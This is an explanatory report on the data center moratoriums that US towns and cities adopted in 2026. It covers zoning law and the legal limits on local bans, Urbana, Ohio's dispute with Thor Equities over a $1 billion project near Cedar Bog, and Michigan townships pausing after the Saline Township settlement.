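# The Data Center Moratoriums of March 2026 in US Towns and Cities

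## Data centers, zoning and the moratorium as a legal tool

In March 2026 several American towns and cities moved to halt the building of data centers, which house the computer servers that run artificial intelligence and most internet services. The legal term for such a halt is a moratorium, a temporary stop on accepting, processing or approving applications for one kind of development. On March 3 the city council of Urbana, Ohio, voted 6–1 for a twelve-month moratorium while a New York firm was preparing a $1 billion project there, WVXU (2026) reported. Ypsilanti, Michigan, adopted one the same day, although it knew of no data center proposal in the city. Monterey Park, California, extended an existing moratorium on March 4 and put a permanent ban on its June ballot. On March 17 Detroit's council asked the mayor to issue no data center permits for two years. On March 23 Boone, North Carolina,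 passed a one-year moratorium, and the president of Baltimore's city council introduced a bill for a moratorium there. Two days later Tulsa's council voted unanimously for a nine-month moratorium, shorter than the year one councilor had first requested, according to the Tulsa Flyer (2026).

### How AI changed the size of a data center

Companies, universities and governments have run data centers for decades, often in a room or on a floor of an ordinary office building. AI changed the scale because the chips that train and run AI models work in large, tightly packed groups that share power and cooling. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, tracks this change through server shipments. Servers shipped as part of a whole rack with shared power and cooling did not exist as a category in 2018. They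 made up over 4% of shipments in 2025 and are forecast to make up nearly 17% in 2030.

The largest data centers, which developers build for one or a few big technology companies, are called hyperscale. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a working paper on local moratoriums across the country, puts a hyperscale building at 250,000 square feet or more. It draws 200 to 400 watts per square foot, up to fifty times as much as a typical commercial building. A 250,000-square-foot building therefore draws 50 to 100 megawatts, and a campus may have several buildings. The permanent staff may number only 50 to 150.

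A megawatt (MW) measures how much power a site draws at one moment. Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon's electricity use* (2026) reports a Harvard-led estimate that 403 US data centers use about 82 terawatt-hours a year, as much as nearly 8 million homes. That is roughly 10,000 kilowatt-hours per home, so one megawatt drawn around the clock matches the use of about 850 homes, and a 100 MW campus at full draw matches about 85,000. Real sites draw less than their grid connection allows. Smith and colleagues put average use at around half of that limit, so the same campus would match about 43,000 homes.

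On that assumption, Smith and colleagues project that the country will need about 17.4 gigawatts of additional data center connections every year from 2024 to 2030, equivalent to 174 campuses of 100 MW. Data centers used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024, and the study's central forecast for 2030 is 11.8%.

### Why the decision falls to local boards

The states, not the federal government, hold the general power to regulate land use, and they have delegated most of it to cities, counties and townships. Bommarito traces this arrangement to a model statute that the Commerce Department first printed in 1924 and that a majority of states adopted in some form within a decade. A billion-dollar project therefore goes before the same township trustees or town council as a new gas station.

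Their instrument is the zoning code, the local law that divides a municipality into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. How much say a board has over a data center depends on where the code puts it:

- If data centers are a permitted use in the district, the developer submits a site plan, a detailed drawing of the project. The board checks it against the code, including the setbacks (the minimum distances from property lines or homes). A plan that meets the code gets approval, however many residents object.
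- If the code makes them a conditional use, the board judges the particular project and can refuse it or attach conditions.
- If the district does not allow them at all, the developer needs a rezoning. That is a change in the law itself, so it normally goes through the planning commission and a public hearing before the elected council votes.

Most zoning codes predate hyperscale data centers, which are not quite warehouses, offices or light industry. Bommarito found that local governments cited this lack of a fitting category more often than any other reason for a moratorium. For example, Orr reported in *Tulsa City Council initiates reevaluation of data center zoning as industry expands* that Tulsa's code classed data centers among uses with no noticeable off-site impacts, such as noise or vibration. Where a code classes a hyperscale campus this way and also lists it as a permitted use,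 a developer can reach the site plan stage without any vote on whether the town wants the project.

A council needs months of drafts and hearings to rewrite its zoning code, and a developer who hears about the changes has an incentive to file before they take effect. A moratorium is meant to keep new projects from being approved under the old rules while the council writes new ones.

### What a moratorium halts, and for how long

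Oklahoma City's moratorium of April 2026 shows how these moratoriums usually work. According to the city's *Oklahoma City Council approves moratorium on new data centers* (2026), staff may not accept new applications, or process or issue rezonings and permits, for building or expanding a data center. The moratorium ends on December 31, 2026, or earlier if the council adopts new zoning rules.

Many councils set a size threshold to exempt server rooms in places like hospitals and banks. Baltimore's bill applied to facilities of 10 MW or more, which is the power demand of about 8,500 homes by the arithmetic above. It used the zoning code to make such facilities a prohibited use everywhere in the city for a year, according to WCBM's *Baltimore City Council introduces one-year moratorium on data centers*. Bommarito calls this an interim zoning ordinance, and it has to go through all the steps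 of an ordinary zoning change. A council can instead halt data center construction under its general power to protect health and safety. This is quicker, but a court may strike the measure down if it decides that the council was really regulating land use and had skipped the required hearings.

Data centers already in operation can keep running during a moratorium. The City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) assured residents of the Illinois city that existing businesses could continue to operate. Projects that have already been approved can usually proceed too. The City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* state that a moratorium does not stop approved projects or rezonings that the council has already adopted.

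Cities disagree about whether a moratorium should cover applications that have been filed but not yet decided. Bommarito advises councils to exempt those that were substantially complete before the moratorium began, and a 2025 Indiana statute forbids applying a moratorium to pending applications. Tulsa exempted both phases of Project Anthem, a large data center under construction in the east of the city, though KJRH reported that the second phase was still going through rezoning. By contrast, a hearing notice from the City of Monterey Park (2026) described a moratorium that bars staff from processing pending applications as well as accepting new ones. Of the 348 moratoriums that Bommarito analyzed, some of them on solar farms or battery storage, 77% contained no exemptions and 59% did not define the use they halted.

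The median length in that collection is 365 days, and six months is also common. Some states limit how long a moratorium can last. Utah allows six months at first. Washington allows six months, or a year if the local government adopts a work plan. California allows only 45 days, but a council can extend that to a total of two years. Monterey Park started with 45 days in January 2026. It then extended the halt to January 2027, as Huang reported in *Monterey Park puts data center ban on June ballot*.

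During the halt the government is supposed to study the problem and write permanent rules, and courts are more willing to uphold a halt that a council has used for this work. North Carolina requires a council to state at the outset what problem it faces, what alternatives it considered, which approvals it is suspending, when the halt ends and what it will do in the meantime. The council may extend the halt only if it has taken all reasonable steps to address the problem. Baltimore's bill included a nine-month study of the effects on the grid, electricity customers, the economy and health, according to Baltimore Fishbowl (2026). The City of Lexington's *Data Centers in Lexington* (2026) records that in October 2026 the Kentucky city's council advanced an amendment removing data processing centers as a principal use in several zones, and asked its planning commission to consider a special data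 center zone. The council also extended its moratorium for about another year, so the study period can outlast the first deadline. Over a third of the texts in Bommarito's collection contain no explicit statement that the government intends to study anything.

### Bans, resolutions and the limits of local power

A permanent ban changes the code with no end date. Monterey Park pursued one alongside its moratorium. Its council sent voters a measure that would prohibit data centers throughout the city, according to the City of Monterey Park's *Monterey Park City Council Places Data Center Prohibition on June 2 Ballot* (2026). A moratorium can also lead to a ban. Groton, Connecticut, first imposed a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those above 12,500. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide from a research group that favors such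 measures, cites this sequence as a strong example. A town may intend to keep data centers out from the start. In Boone, Watauga Online's *Boone Town Council Passes One-Year Data Center Moratorium 5-0* (2026) described the year as time to develop rules and prohibitions that would do so.

A non-binding resolution like Detroit's, by contrast, does not halt anything. Whitaker (2026) submitted the draft, *Resolution Urging Administration to Implement a Moratorium on Data Centers*, on behalf of the city council's policy staff. The council asked Mayor Mary Sheffield to withhold permits, as Michigan Public's *Detroit City Council asks mayor to consider data center moratorium* (2026) reported, and left the decision to her. Months later, Sheffield had not taken up the request, according to Planet Detroit.

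In many states only an ordinance, which has the force of law, can suspend a zoning ordinance, but Georgia's courts have accepted moratoriums that counties adopted by resolution. Ypsilanti passed both a 60-day emergency ordinance and a 365-day resolution. The ordinance put the city in a stronger position against a lawsuit, according to WEMU's *City of Ypsilanti passes data center moratorium* (2026).

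Three legal ideas limit what a council can do with any of these instruments.

A vested right is a developer's right to finish a project under the rules in force at an earlier point. In some states, that point comes when the developer files a complete application, while in others the developer must first hold a permit and have spent substantial money in reliance on it. The date of a moratorium can therefore matter as much as its content.

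Exclusionary zoning bars a lawful land use from an entire municipality. Some states, including Michigan, restrict it, so a town there that wants no data centers may still have to allow them in some district. A temporary halt is easier to defend against an exclusionary zoning challenge than a permanent ban.

Preemption occurs when a higher level of government overrides or removes a local government's power to regulate. West Virginia did this in 2025 with House Bill 2014, which bars counties and municipalities from imposing or enforcing local laws on data centers.

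A local government may also lack the power to impose a moratorium. Many states give cities broad authority over their own affairs but give counties or townships only the powers that the legislature has expressly granted. Bommarito reads the case law as barring Virginia's localities from imposing moratoriums at all. Loudoun County, the largest data center market in the world, instead took the slower course of changing data centers from a permitted use to a conditional one. In Hood County, Texas, commissioners rejected a proposed moratorium after a state senator wrote that they had no authority to adopt it and threatened legal action, according to States Newsroom's *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* (2026).

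### The moratoriums before March 2026

Local governments had been using moratoriums on data centers for more than a year by March 2026. Marshall County, Indiana, adopted a two-year moratorium in February 2025 that also covered solar farms, battery storage and carbon capture. In Georgia, Douglas County, near Atlanta, halted data centers for 90 days in March 2025, and nearby Coweta County adopted a 180-day moratorium in May to review its policies and zoning code, according to Government Technology's *Madison, Wis., Joins Other Local Govts. in Data Center Pause*. Coweta was facing "Project Sail", a proposal that Bommarito puts at about $17 billion on roughly 830 acres. About 1,750 people signed a petition against it.

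In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, became one of the first cities in the country to stop data center construction for a year. The next month the trustees of Jerome Township, northwest of Columbus, Ohio, voted unanimously to stop taking or deciding data center zoning applications for nine months. They wanted time to deal with noise, lighting and buffers between the sites and their neighbors. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, a trade group, reported the vote in *Central Ohio Township Places Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025) and complained that "vilification" of data centers was on the rise.

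Madison, Wisconsin, unanimously adopted a one-year moratorium in January 2026. It covered data and telecommunications centers of more than 10,000 square feet but exempted those inside or supporting an existing business. The Greater Madison Chamber of Commerce objected that a year was too long and would hurt the city's technology sector. Council member Tag Evers answered that the city was not trying to shut the industry out. Another member, John Guequierre, assumed that Madison would have data centers and wanted to decide which ones.

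The same month, Lordstown, Ohio, stopped taking data center applications for up to 180 days and set up a committee on the subject (WFMJ, *Lordstown Council approves six-month pause on new data centers*). The New Orleans City Council (2026) also imposed a moratorium that month while its planning commission held hearings on zoning rules. Baltimore County and Carroll County in Maryland followed in February, according to CBS News. Bommarito's inventory lists 59 moratoriums from 2025 and 130 from the first four months of 2026, though it mixes adopted with proposed measures and includes a few on solar and battery storage.

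## Urbana, Ohio: a moratorium against a $1 billion project

Urbana, a small city in western Ohio, changed its zoning code to allow data centers in April 2025, less than a year before its council voted to halt them. In between, the New York real estate firm Thor Equities bought about 130 acres on the south side of the city and applied to build a $1 billion data center there. The dispute since then has centered on whether the city could still reverse its decision to allow data centers.

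### How data centers became a permitted use

The project began in early 2024, when Highland, a real estate developer, approached the Champaign County commissioners about buying county farmland for an industrial park. The commissioners later wrote that nobody had mentioned a data center to them at that point, according to *County Commissioners address public concerns over proposed Urbana data center*, from the local news site Peak of Ohio. They signed a contract to sell 94 acres at $35,000 an acre. The contract's stated purpose was light industrial and commercial development, according to the Springfield News-Sun's *Urbana neighbors, Cedar Bog advocates push back against data center*.

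Meanwhile, the city agreed with Highland to annex the wider site. On April 22, 2025, the council completed the annexation and zoned the land M-1 (manufacturing). It also passed two changes to the zoning code, which defined a new land use, "Computing Infrastructure Providers, Data Processing, Web Hosting, and Related Services", and made it a permitted use in the M-1 district.

In February 2026 the City of Urbana (2026) published a timeline of these decisions in response to complaints about secrecy. Both zoning changes passed 7–0 after three readings, and nobody from the public commented at the hearing. The city says it added the language because a data center had come up as a possibility in early conversations about the industrial park. But the definition doesn't contain the words "data center", and the council added definitions of car washes and dog washes at the same meetings. The council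 acted in public, as the city insists, but the wording gave residents little warning.

Thor did not yet own any of the land. It bought 47 acres in August 2025 for just over $2 million, and just over 80 more in November for just over $3 million. Its representatives later told the council that in mid-2025 they had begun to study the site for a data center or other industrial use.

On November 4, 2025, the council voted 5–2 to create a Community Reinvestment Area, a zone in which an Ohio city can offer property tax abatements to encourage building. *Urbana backed down from rules paving way for big data centers* (2026), from the regional public radio station WYSO, describes this vote as approval of an abatement agreement with the developer, Thor. According to the city's timeline, however, the vote created only the zone. Any abatement would have needed a separate agreement and another council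 vote, and the city had signed no such agreement with Thor.

That second vote would have been the council's only remaining say over the project. Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council met with data center questions* covered a meeting in early 2026 where Councilman Cledis Scott told residents that a project would never come before the council if the planning commission approved it and the developer asked for no abatement or other incentive. Mayor Bill Bean said at the same meeting that no definitive plans for a data center had been discussed.

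### The Urbana Technology Hub

The council heard a description of the project on February 17, 2026. Thor planned a single-story building of about 460,000 square feet and 40 feet in height, next to a factory owned by the electrical manufacturer Rittal. An earth bank would partly hide it from Route 68. Peak of Ohio's *Data center talk stirs controversy at Urbana City Council meeting* lists the promises that came with the plan:

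- Closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same liquid, would keep water use at the level of a standard office building.
- The company would pay for the necessary grid upgrades, and electric rates for homes and businesses would not rise because of the project.
- The building would include sound-dampening measures, and backup generators would run only for tests and emergencies.
- Construction would create more than 1,000 temporary jobs, and the finished site 30 to 80 permanent ones.

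The report of the presentation gives no figure for the site's power draw. At Bommarito's range for hyperscale buildings, 200 to 400 watts per square foot, a building of this size would draw roughly 90 to 180 MW. It would cover only about 11 of the 230 acres that Thor eventually assembled. Baxtel's *Thor Equities*, an industry database entry, describes the building as a first phase.

Residents also did not know whose servers the building would hold. Thor described the uses in general terms, such as cloud storage, social media and emergency response systems. CyrusOne, a Texas company that develops and operates data centers, joined the project a few weeks before the March vote. Oladimeji (2026) reported in *Thor Equities Plans 460,000 Sq ft Data Center Near Urbana* that Thor had still not disclosed an end user as of April, and that the end user would pay for the grid and transmission upgrades.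 The promise about grid costs therefore depended partly on an undisclosed company.

Thor's main argument was tax revenue. Peak of Ohio's *Thor Equities highlights economic impact of proposed Urbana data center* gives the projection as more than $3 million a year for the city and $2.8 million for its schools. The city's share would equal about 34% of its 2026 budget of $8.8 million. But the numbers came from Thor's internal analysis, which used its own estimates of the investment and of future property values. The projection, as reported, does not specify a tax abatement, which matters because Thor had offered to set its noise limits in a Community Reinvestment Area agreement, the kind that would grant one. Charles Thiel, the school superintendent, learned of the project from the local media. When he asked about the $2.8 million, the city replied that it would notify the district if negotiations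 over an agreement began.

### The vote of March 3

Thor submitted its site plan to the city's Building and Zoning Board of Appeals in February, and the board rejected it shortly afterward. The board's reasons do not appear in the press coverage or the city's timeline. On February 26 the city said it had "not received a completed site plan" from the developer, which may mean officials considered the application incomplete. Thor maintains that the board rejected the plan improperly.

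On February 17, with about 50 residents present, the council voted 5–2 to take a proposed twelve-month moratorium off its agenda. Opposition then grew quickly. Residents set up a website and two online petitions, and the law director, Mark Feinstein, used his authority to put the moratorium back on the agenda for March 3. In *Cedar Bog update*, the naturalist McCormac (2026) estimated that about 400 people came to that meeting, and counted 4,558 signatures on one petition and several thousand on the other. McCormac had shared a link to one of the petitions on a nature blog, so the totals do not measure opinion in Urbana alone, but the turnout at the meeting was large for a small city.

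Representatives of the developers addressed the council before it voted. Council members asked why they had come forward only after residents objected. When asked what they would do if the moratorium passed, the representatives did not say, according to WVXU's *Urbana passes moratorium on new data centers, leaving $1B proposal in limbo*. Raj Vohra of Thor said he hoped a moratorium would be unnecessary because the company had followed the process and the existing zoning rules. Chris O'Grady of CyrusOne said the site would use as much water each day as 12 homes and would not raise bills for customers of AES Ohio, the local electric utility.

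The Urbana City Council passed the moratorium 6–1. It halts new data centers of more than 10,000 square feet for twelve months, exempts existing ones and lets the council end or extend the halt. Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council approves moratorium to suspend progress on data center project* reports that the city planned to use the time to study data centers' effects on water, electricity, noise, the environment and property values.

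The board had already rejected the site plan, so the moratorium mainly stopped Thor from trying again. Without it, the company could have submitted a corrected plan while data centers were still a permitted use in the M-1 district, and the board would have had to approve it if it met the code. The council passed the moratorium by resolution rather than by ordinance, which may have left it open to challenge.

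### Cedar Bog and the groundwater

Residents raised concerns about noise, air pollution, utility bills and the loss of farmland. An elementary and junior high school stands across the street from the site, and an assisted living home with 126 residents is just down the road. The objection specific to Urbana was about Cedar Bog, a nature preserve one and a half to two miles southwest of the site.

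Despite its name, Cedar Bog is a fen, a wetland fed mainly by groundwater rather than rain. The water stays at 50 to 55 degrees Fahrenheit all year, which has preserved a remnant of northern forest there for more than 10,000 years, according to Judy Page, president of the nonprofit Cedar Bog Association. The preserve contains 40% of Ohio's rare and endangered plant species. The data center site lies over the recharge area of the aquifer that feeds the fen, so rain falling on the site soaks into the same groundwater.

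A data center there could reduce the fen's water flow by pumping heavily from the aquifer, or contaminate the water through runoff or a spill. Madison Sheppard, the preserve's manager, told WYSO that even a change in temperature would drastically alter the fen's hydrology, and therefore its plants and wildlife (*Urbana begins walking back zoning changes that permitted data centers*, 2026).

McCormac wrote that the center's "enormous water needs" would undoubtedly lead it to tap the aquifer, and WYSO noted that a data center can consume millions of gallons a day for cooling. But Thor's design uses closed-loop cooling, which needs far less water on site than evaporative cooling. The developers' figure, equivalent to the water use of 12 homes, is only a few thousand gallons a day. If they kept to it, pumping for the data center would hardly threaten an aquifer that already supplies several counties,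 farms and cities.

However, the promise about cooling does not cover runoff or contamination, which were central to Page's case. Page argued that the project's effects on the bog were uncertain and that nobody could repair any damage: "Once it's gone, it's gone." By that reasoning, the developer must show that the site is safe before building. The association planned to commission its own studies and consult water officials and data center experts during the moratorium.

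Residents also doubted that anyone would enforce the developers' commitments. As of March, the developers had made them only at meetings and on a website. The city's only contract concerning the site was the pre-annexation agreement with Highland, which predated Thor's plans. A conditional use permit could have made the limits on water and noise binding, but the city had made data centers a permitted use, which doesn't require one.

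### From a study to a repeal

The city set up a committee to study data centers, with seats for residents, the schools, the county, the council and Cedar Bog. According to its mission statement, the committee would recommend "specific, measurable standards" that any data center in Urbana must meet, which left open the possibility that one might still be built.

On April 21, the council discussed the committee's mission and, without waiting for the standards, voted unanimously to start undoing the 2025 zoning change, according to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council takes action on data center zoning ordinances*. The motion was not on the agenda. The resolution that formally sent the repeal to the planning commission passed 4–2 on May 4, and the commission recommended the repeal 7–0 later that month. The council held a public hearing on June 9 and passed the repeal unanimously on June 16. People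 in the room applauded, according to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council reverses data center zoning change* (2026).

The repeal went through the ordinary steps of a zoning change, including the hearing, so it avoids the possible weakness of the March resolution. It also left the committee with little to do. Reports of the June vote cite the planning commission's recommendation and months of public opposition, but no findings from the committee. The study had barely begun when the council began the repeal, so a lawyer for Thor could argue that the moratorium was meant to delay one project until the council could ban it.

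Thor kept buying land throughout. On June 5, eleven days before the final vote, it paid about $3.4 million for nearly 100 more acres, which could have given the site another entrance from Route 68.

### Thor Equities v. Urbana

Thor had already appealed to the Champaign County Court of Common Pleas in May over the city's handling of the project. On June 19, three days after the repeal, it also sued the city, the council and the zoning appeals board in the federal court for the Southern District of Ohio. Peak of Ohio's *Thor Equities files federal lawsuit against Urbana over data center project* (2026) reports that the suit alleges violations of the city charter, the zoning code, Ohio law and constitutional protections.

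Part of Thor's case is that it relied on the city's decisions. It argues that "through successive and deliberate actions, the City paved the way" for a data center by annexing the land, rezoning it and writing data centers into its code. The company says it spent more than $19.6 million because of those decisions.

The city's own timeline helps Thor because it describes the developer's 2025 land purchases as made "in reliance on" the two zoning ordinances, which is almost exactly what Thor needs to prove. The city was trying to show that it had acted openly, but it may have conceded that Thor had trusted the rules. The full sum is harder to defend. The reported land purchases total about $8.5 million, and coverage of the suit does not break down the rest. Thor made the $3.4 million purchase in June, three months into the moratorium, when the council was already considering the repeal. Unless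 an earlier contract bound Thor to buy, it is hard to see how it could have spent that money believing the zoning would last.

Thor also argues that the rules in force when it filed its site plan must govern the project. Data centers were a permitted use in February, and Thor reads the case law as barring a city from later forbidding a use that was allowed on the filing date. If a court agrees, neither the moratorium nor the repeal would determine the outcome of that application.

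This argument depends on whether Thor's application was complete, not on how much Thor spent. The city stated on February 26 that it had received no completed site plan. If the board rejected the plan because documents were missing, Thor's right may never have vested. If the plan was complete and met the code, the board should have approved it, and the later votes came too late. The Business Journal's *Developers Petition Ohio Supreme Court in Lordstown Data Center Project* reported on a similar dispute brought to the court from Lordstown, where a developer submitted plans two weeks before the village council voted for a ban.

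On the day the suit was filed, city officials said they had not yet reviewed it, and the city then declined to comment. It had 21 days to respond in court. The news coverage does not include its legal defense, so the February timeline remains the fullest public statement of the city's side.

### The November ban

On July 7 residents began collecting signatures on two petitions, one to amend the city charter to ban hyperscale data centers and the other to recall Mayor Bean. James Cropper, who started the recall petition, said that residents felt lied to and betrayed. Bean had argued since February that every step took place in public meetings with recorded votes. Feinstein, the law director, resigned around the time the petitions began, according to WYSO's *Two Urbana residents start petitions in response to data center dispute* (2026).

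Nicole Nawman, who lives half a mile from the site, led the petition for the ban and handed in the signatures within about a week. A charter amendment would bind later councils, because only another public vote could reverse it. By August the council had approved the measure for the ballot (The Marietta Times, 2026), and voters passed it on November 3. *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (Martinez-Smiley, 2026) describes this and several other local results as a backlash.

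The ban covers data centers larger than 7.5 MW, according to Baxtel. That is about the average demand of 6,400 homes, and perhaps a twelfth of what Thor's first building would draw even at the low end of Bommarito's range. So the ban allows a small data center but not the Urbana Technology Hub.

In July, Nawman was unsure whether the amendment would affect Thor's existing proposal, and the vote has not settled the question. Voters in Trenton, another southwest Ohio city, passed a similar ban on the same day. *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban* (Nissley, 2026) reports that the developer Prologis has sued to keep that ban from applying to a project that already has permits. Thor has a weaker position because the board rejected its only reported site plan.

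At some point after suing, Thor offered the city a $50 million settlement that would cap the campus at 2 million square feet. Baxtel, the only source for this offer, does not explain who would pay or on what terms. The cap is more than four times the size of the building Thor presented to the council in February, which gives some support to residents' suspicion that the first plan was only a beginning. A single-story campus of that size would put about 46 acres of the aquifer's recharge area under roofs, compared with 11 for the first building.

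There is no public record of the city accepting the offer or of a ruling in either lawsuit. It is unclear whether the recall petition gathered enough signatures or whether the sale of the county's 94 acres closed. Baxtel lists the project as "in doubt". The moratorium runs until March 2027, but Thor still could not build after it expires, because the repeal and the November ban would remain in force. To build, Thor would need a court order, a settlement or another vote by the residents.

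## Michigan: dozens of townships and cities pause

By the spring of 2026, Michigan had one of the densest clusters of data center moratoriums in the country. Unlike Urbana's council, which acted to stop one project, many Michigan boards voted for a pause with no application before them. They had watched Saline Township, a farming community near Ann Arbor, refuse a data center in 2025 and end up with one anyway.

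### Why developers came to Michigan

Late in 2024 the state legislature narrowly approved an exemption from Michigan's 6% sales and use tax for large data centers. To qualify, a developer must invest $250 million, provide 30 jobs at 150% of the regional median wage and meet certain clean energy requirements, according to *Data Center Zoning Considerations* (Anema, 2026), a municipal lawyer's talk to the Michigan Townships Association. A company that buys $1 billion of exempt equipment saves $60 million. Bridge Michigan put the possible savings at hundreds of millions of dollars per facility, because the exemption runs until at least 2050.

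Michigan also has a cool climate and plenty of fresh water, which help cool data centers. Michael Homier, a lawyer who advises municipalities, said that relatively cheap land draws technology companies to farming areas. Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking* cites a count of at least 30 AI-related projects that developers had built or were working on.

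Within months of the tax vote, worried local officials began calling the Michigan Municipal League, an association of local governments. Shanna Draheim, its policy director, told Bridge Michigan that small towns had written their industrial rules for small factories and warehouses but were now dealing with "huge, global entities with a lot of money". Her team told officials it was fine to "pump the brakes" while they worked out what to ask.

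Some residents had already fought a large project. Marjorie Steele, who runs a group that opposes data center expansion, began by protesting a battery plant that Gotion wanted to build outside Big Rapids. Gotion's plan has since failed, and Steele said the campaign "set the model for fighting back". Green Charter Township, where the plant would have stood, adopted a data center moratorium in December 2025. Neighboring Big Rapids Charter Township followed in February.

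An early case was Howell Township, between Detroit and Lansing, where a developer wanted the board to rezone about 1,000 acres for a $1 billion hyperscale campus. Tim Boal, a board member, said the backlash was like nothing he had seen in six years in local government. The board adopted a six-month moratorium on November 20, 2025, and the developer withdrew in December, saying it wanted to give the township time to write its rules. Other boards could take this as evidence that a pause might be enough to send a developer elsewhere. Steve DelBianco, who heads the technology trade group NetChoice, made a similar point when he said of the industry, "We look for communities that want us."

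### The Saline Township settlement

Related Digital, the developer in Saline Township, did not leave. It asked the township to rezone 575 acres of farmland for a campus that would serve Oracle and OpenAI, with roughly 2.2 million square feet of buildings. The campus would need 1,400 MW of power capacity. *What Michigan Local Governments Should Know About Data Centers* (2026), a University of Michigan guide for local officials, compares that with Michigan's total generating capacity of just over 32,000 MW, so the campus would need the equivalent of more than 4% of the state's capacity.

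The land was zoned for agriculture. The township's master plan, the long-range document on which a Michigan municipality bases its zoning, marked the area for farming and rural preservation. After heavy opposition from residents, the planning commission and the township board both voted against the rezoning, saying it conflicted with the plan.

Related Digital and the landowners then sued the township for exclusionary zoning, which the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act forbids only if there is a demonstrated need for the land use and suitable land exists. The township agreed to a consent judgment, which is a settlement that a court enters as its own order. Related Digital is building the data center under that judgment.

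Kathryn Haushalter, who lives near the site, tried to join the case to contest the settlement. In February 2026 a Washtenaw County judge refused, partly because the case was closed and her request came too late, as WXYZ's *Judge rules against Saline Township resident's motion to intervene* (2026) reported. The judge did not rule on whether the settlement was proper. By then construction had been going on for weeks, and Haushalter could hear trucks and backup alarms from indoors.

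Because the township settled, no court decided whether its zoning was exclusionary. The township had at least two arguments that it was not. Anema notes that one of its existing districts, Industrial/Research, would have allowed a data center, so the township had not clearly excluded them everywhere. It could also have disputed that data centers meet a demonstrated need. Homier asked whether they do, "or are we just getting these facilities because of tax breaks". The case is therefore weak evidence of what Michigan law requires, but better evidence of how a small township fares against a developer that can afford a long lawsuit. Anema told township officials to expect AI companies to "aggressively fight against municipalities".

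On June 10, 2026, Saline Township adopted a one-year moratorium on industrial development. The township clerk did not expect it to affect the data center. The board's remaining role there is to supervise the project. According to The Sun Times News' *Saline Township Approves Industrial Moratorium as Data Center Work Continues* (2026), two township inspectors visit the site daily, and the board has asked for more frequent groundwater readings. The developer will pay for an acoustics firm to review the noise.

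### Pause first, then write the rules

Municipal lawyers routinely cited Saline when advising local officials. Anema, who calls it a "cautionary tale", told officials that "rural character" and a master plan "will not save you". Anema advised them to adopt an ordinance on data centers even if they hope none is ever built in their community, and to consider a moratorium while they write it.

If a zoning code doesn't mention data centers, they may be unlawful everywhere in the township, and a developer could then allege exclusionary zoning. A township that names a district for them can refuse to rezone a cornfield because it has already set aside land elsewhere. Anema recommends making data centers a special land use, the Michigan term for a conditional use, with measurable limits on matters such as noise, cooling, lighting and traffic. A developer must be able to meet those limits, because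 a court might treat impossible ones as a ban.

Many residents wanted a ban. Catherine Mullhaupt of the Michigan Townships Association said that officials new to the subject all start by asking, "can't we just say no?" By the time Sylvan Township's board adopted a six-month moratorium, its supervisor, Amanda Nimke, had accepted that the board couldn't stop data centers but could keep them out of places where they would "undermine a community".

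The legal basis for a moratorium is uncertain. No Michigan statute expressly authorizes one, although courts have accepted them in limited circumstances. According to Anema, a defensible moratorium has a time limit, written findings, a link to work on the ordinance or master plan, and a basis in health, safety and welfare. A firm that represents developers reads the law similarly in National Law Review's *Michigan's Data Center Moment* (2026). It writes that a municipality can use a moratorium "either as a shield or as a sword", and it tells clients that broad moratoriums are more open to challenge.

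Christopher Patterson, another municipal lawyer, told Michigan Public that courts have generally upheld pauses of six months to a year, but he thought this might be too little time. A board has to decide in its master plan where data centers could go, choose the zoning districts, and then set standards for each size of facility, often after studies of water, electric capacity and noise.

### The March 2026 votes

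Some boards already had a data center project to deal with in March. Lyon Township, northwest of Detroit, voted on March 2 to stop taking applications until September 8, after nearly three hours of public comment, as Rajkovic reported in *Lyon Twp Board Enacts Six-Month Moratorium on New Data Center Projects* (2026). The vote did not affect Project Flex, a 1.8 million-square-foot campus that the township had already approved.

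Gibraltar, a city of just under 5,000 people on the Detroit River, adopted a one-year moratorium on March 9. The developer Raeden had already submitted a site plan for a 100 MW data center in an existing building at the former McLouth Steel plant. The city's zoning permitted a data center there but set no specific standards for one. Councilmember Kathy LaPointe said the planning commission needed time and should not "get pressured into making a fast-track decision", Planet Detroit reported. The moratorium is worded as a "blanket prohibition" but includes a waiver provision, which opponents feared Raeden would use.

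Homier and others have argued that data centers belong on old industrial land rather than farmland, and the Gibraltar site is old industrial land. Raeden said it would use closed-loop cooling and at most 600 gallons of water a day. Opponents still objected to the project's power demand and its location across the road from Humbug Marsh, part of a wildlife refuge. On March 23 the council hired the consultancy McKenna to draft data center rules, according to the City of Gibraltar's *Data Center FAQ* (2026).

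As in Urbana, the developer filed while the city's code allowed the use. In March, Raeden's chief operating officer, Jason Green, said he disliked litigation and that without community support "there's no reason for us to be here". On August 17 Raeden and the property's owner sued Gibraltar in federal court, arguing that the city should have reviewed the plan under the rules already in force.

York Township, south of Ann Arbor, adopted a six-month moratorium on large commercial data centers on March 10. Its official notice, printed in The Sun Times News' *York Charter Twp* (2026), shows that the board adopted the ordinance a month after its first reading in February. The township was expecting a possible 412-acre project on land owned by Toyota, according to *Michigan Moratoria* (2026), the state page of Bommarito's inventory.

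Waterford Township, a suburb northwest of Detroit, adopted a six-month moratorium on March 23, with the option of an extension and no specific project on record. It used both a zoning ordinance and a resolution. The township said its code predates large data centers and lacks standards for things like noise, buffers, water use and fuel storage. The board directed staff and the planning commission to study the effects and draft amendments. This is close to the moratorium that Anema recommends.

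Monitor Township, near Bay City, adopted a one-year moratorium on March 26 by a vote of 4–2. The township's *Special Township Board Meeting of March 26, 2026* (2026) records a 52-minute hearing on a park grant, which closed at 5:55 p.m. The board then approved the grant application, passed the moratorium on second reading and adjourned at 5:56. A moratorium could be routine business for a board that already had a lawyer's draft. The minutes record no reasons for the two votes against.

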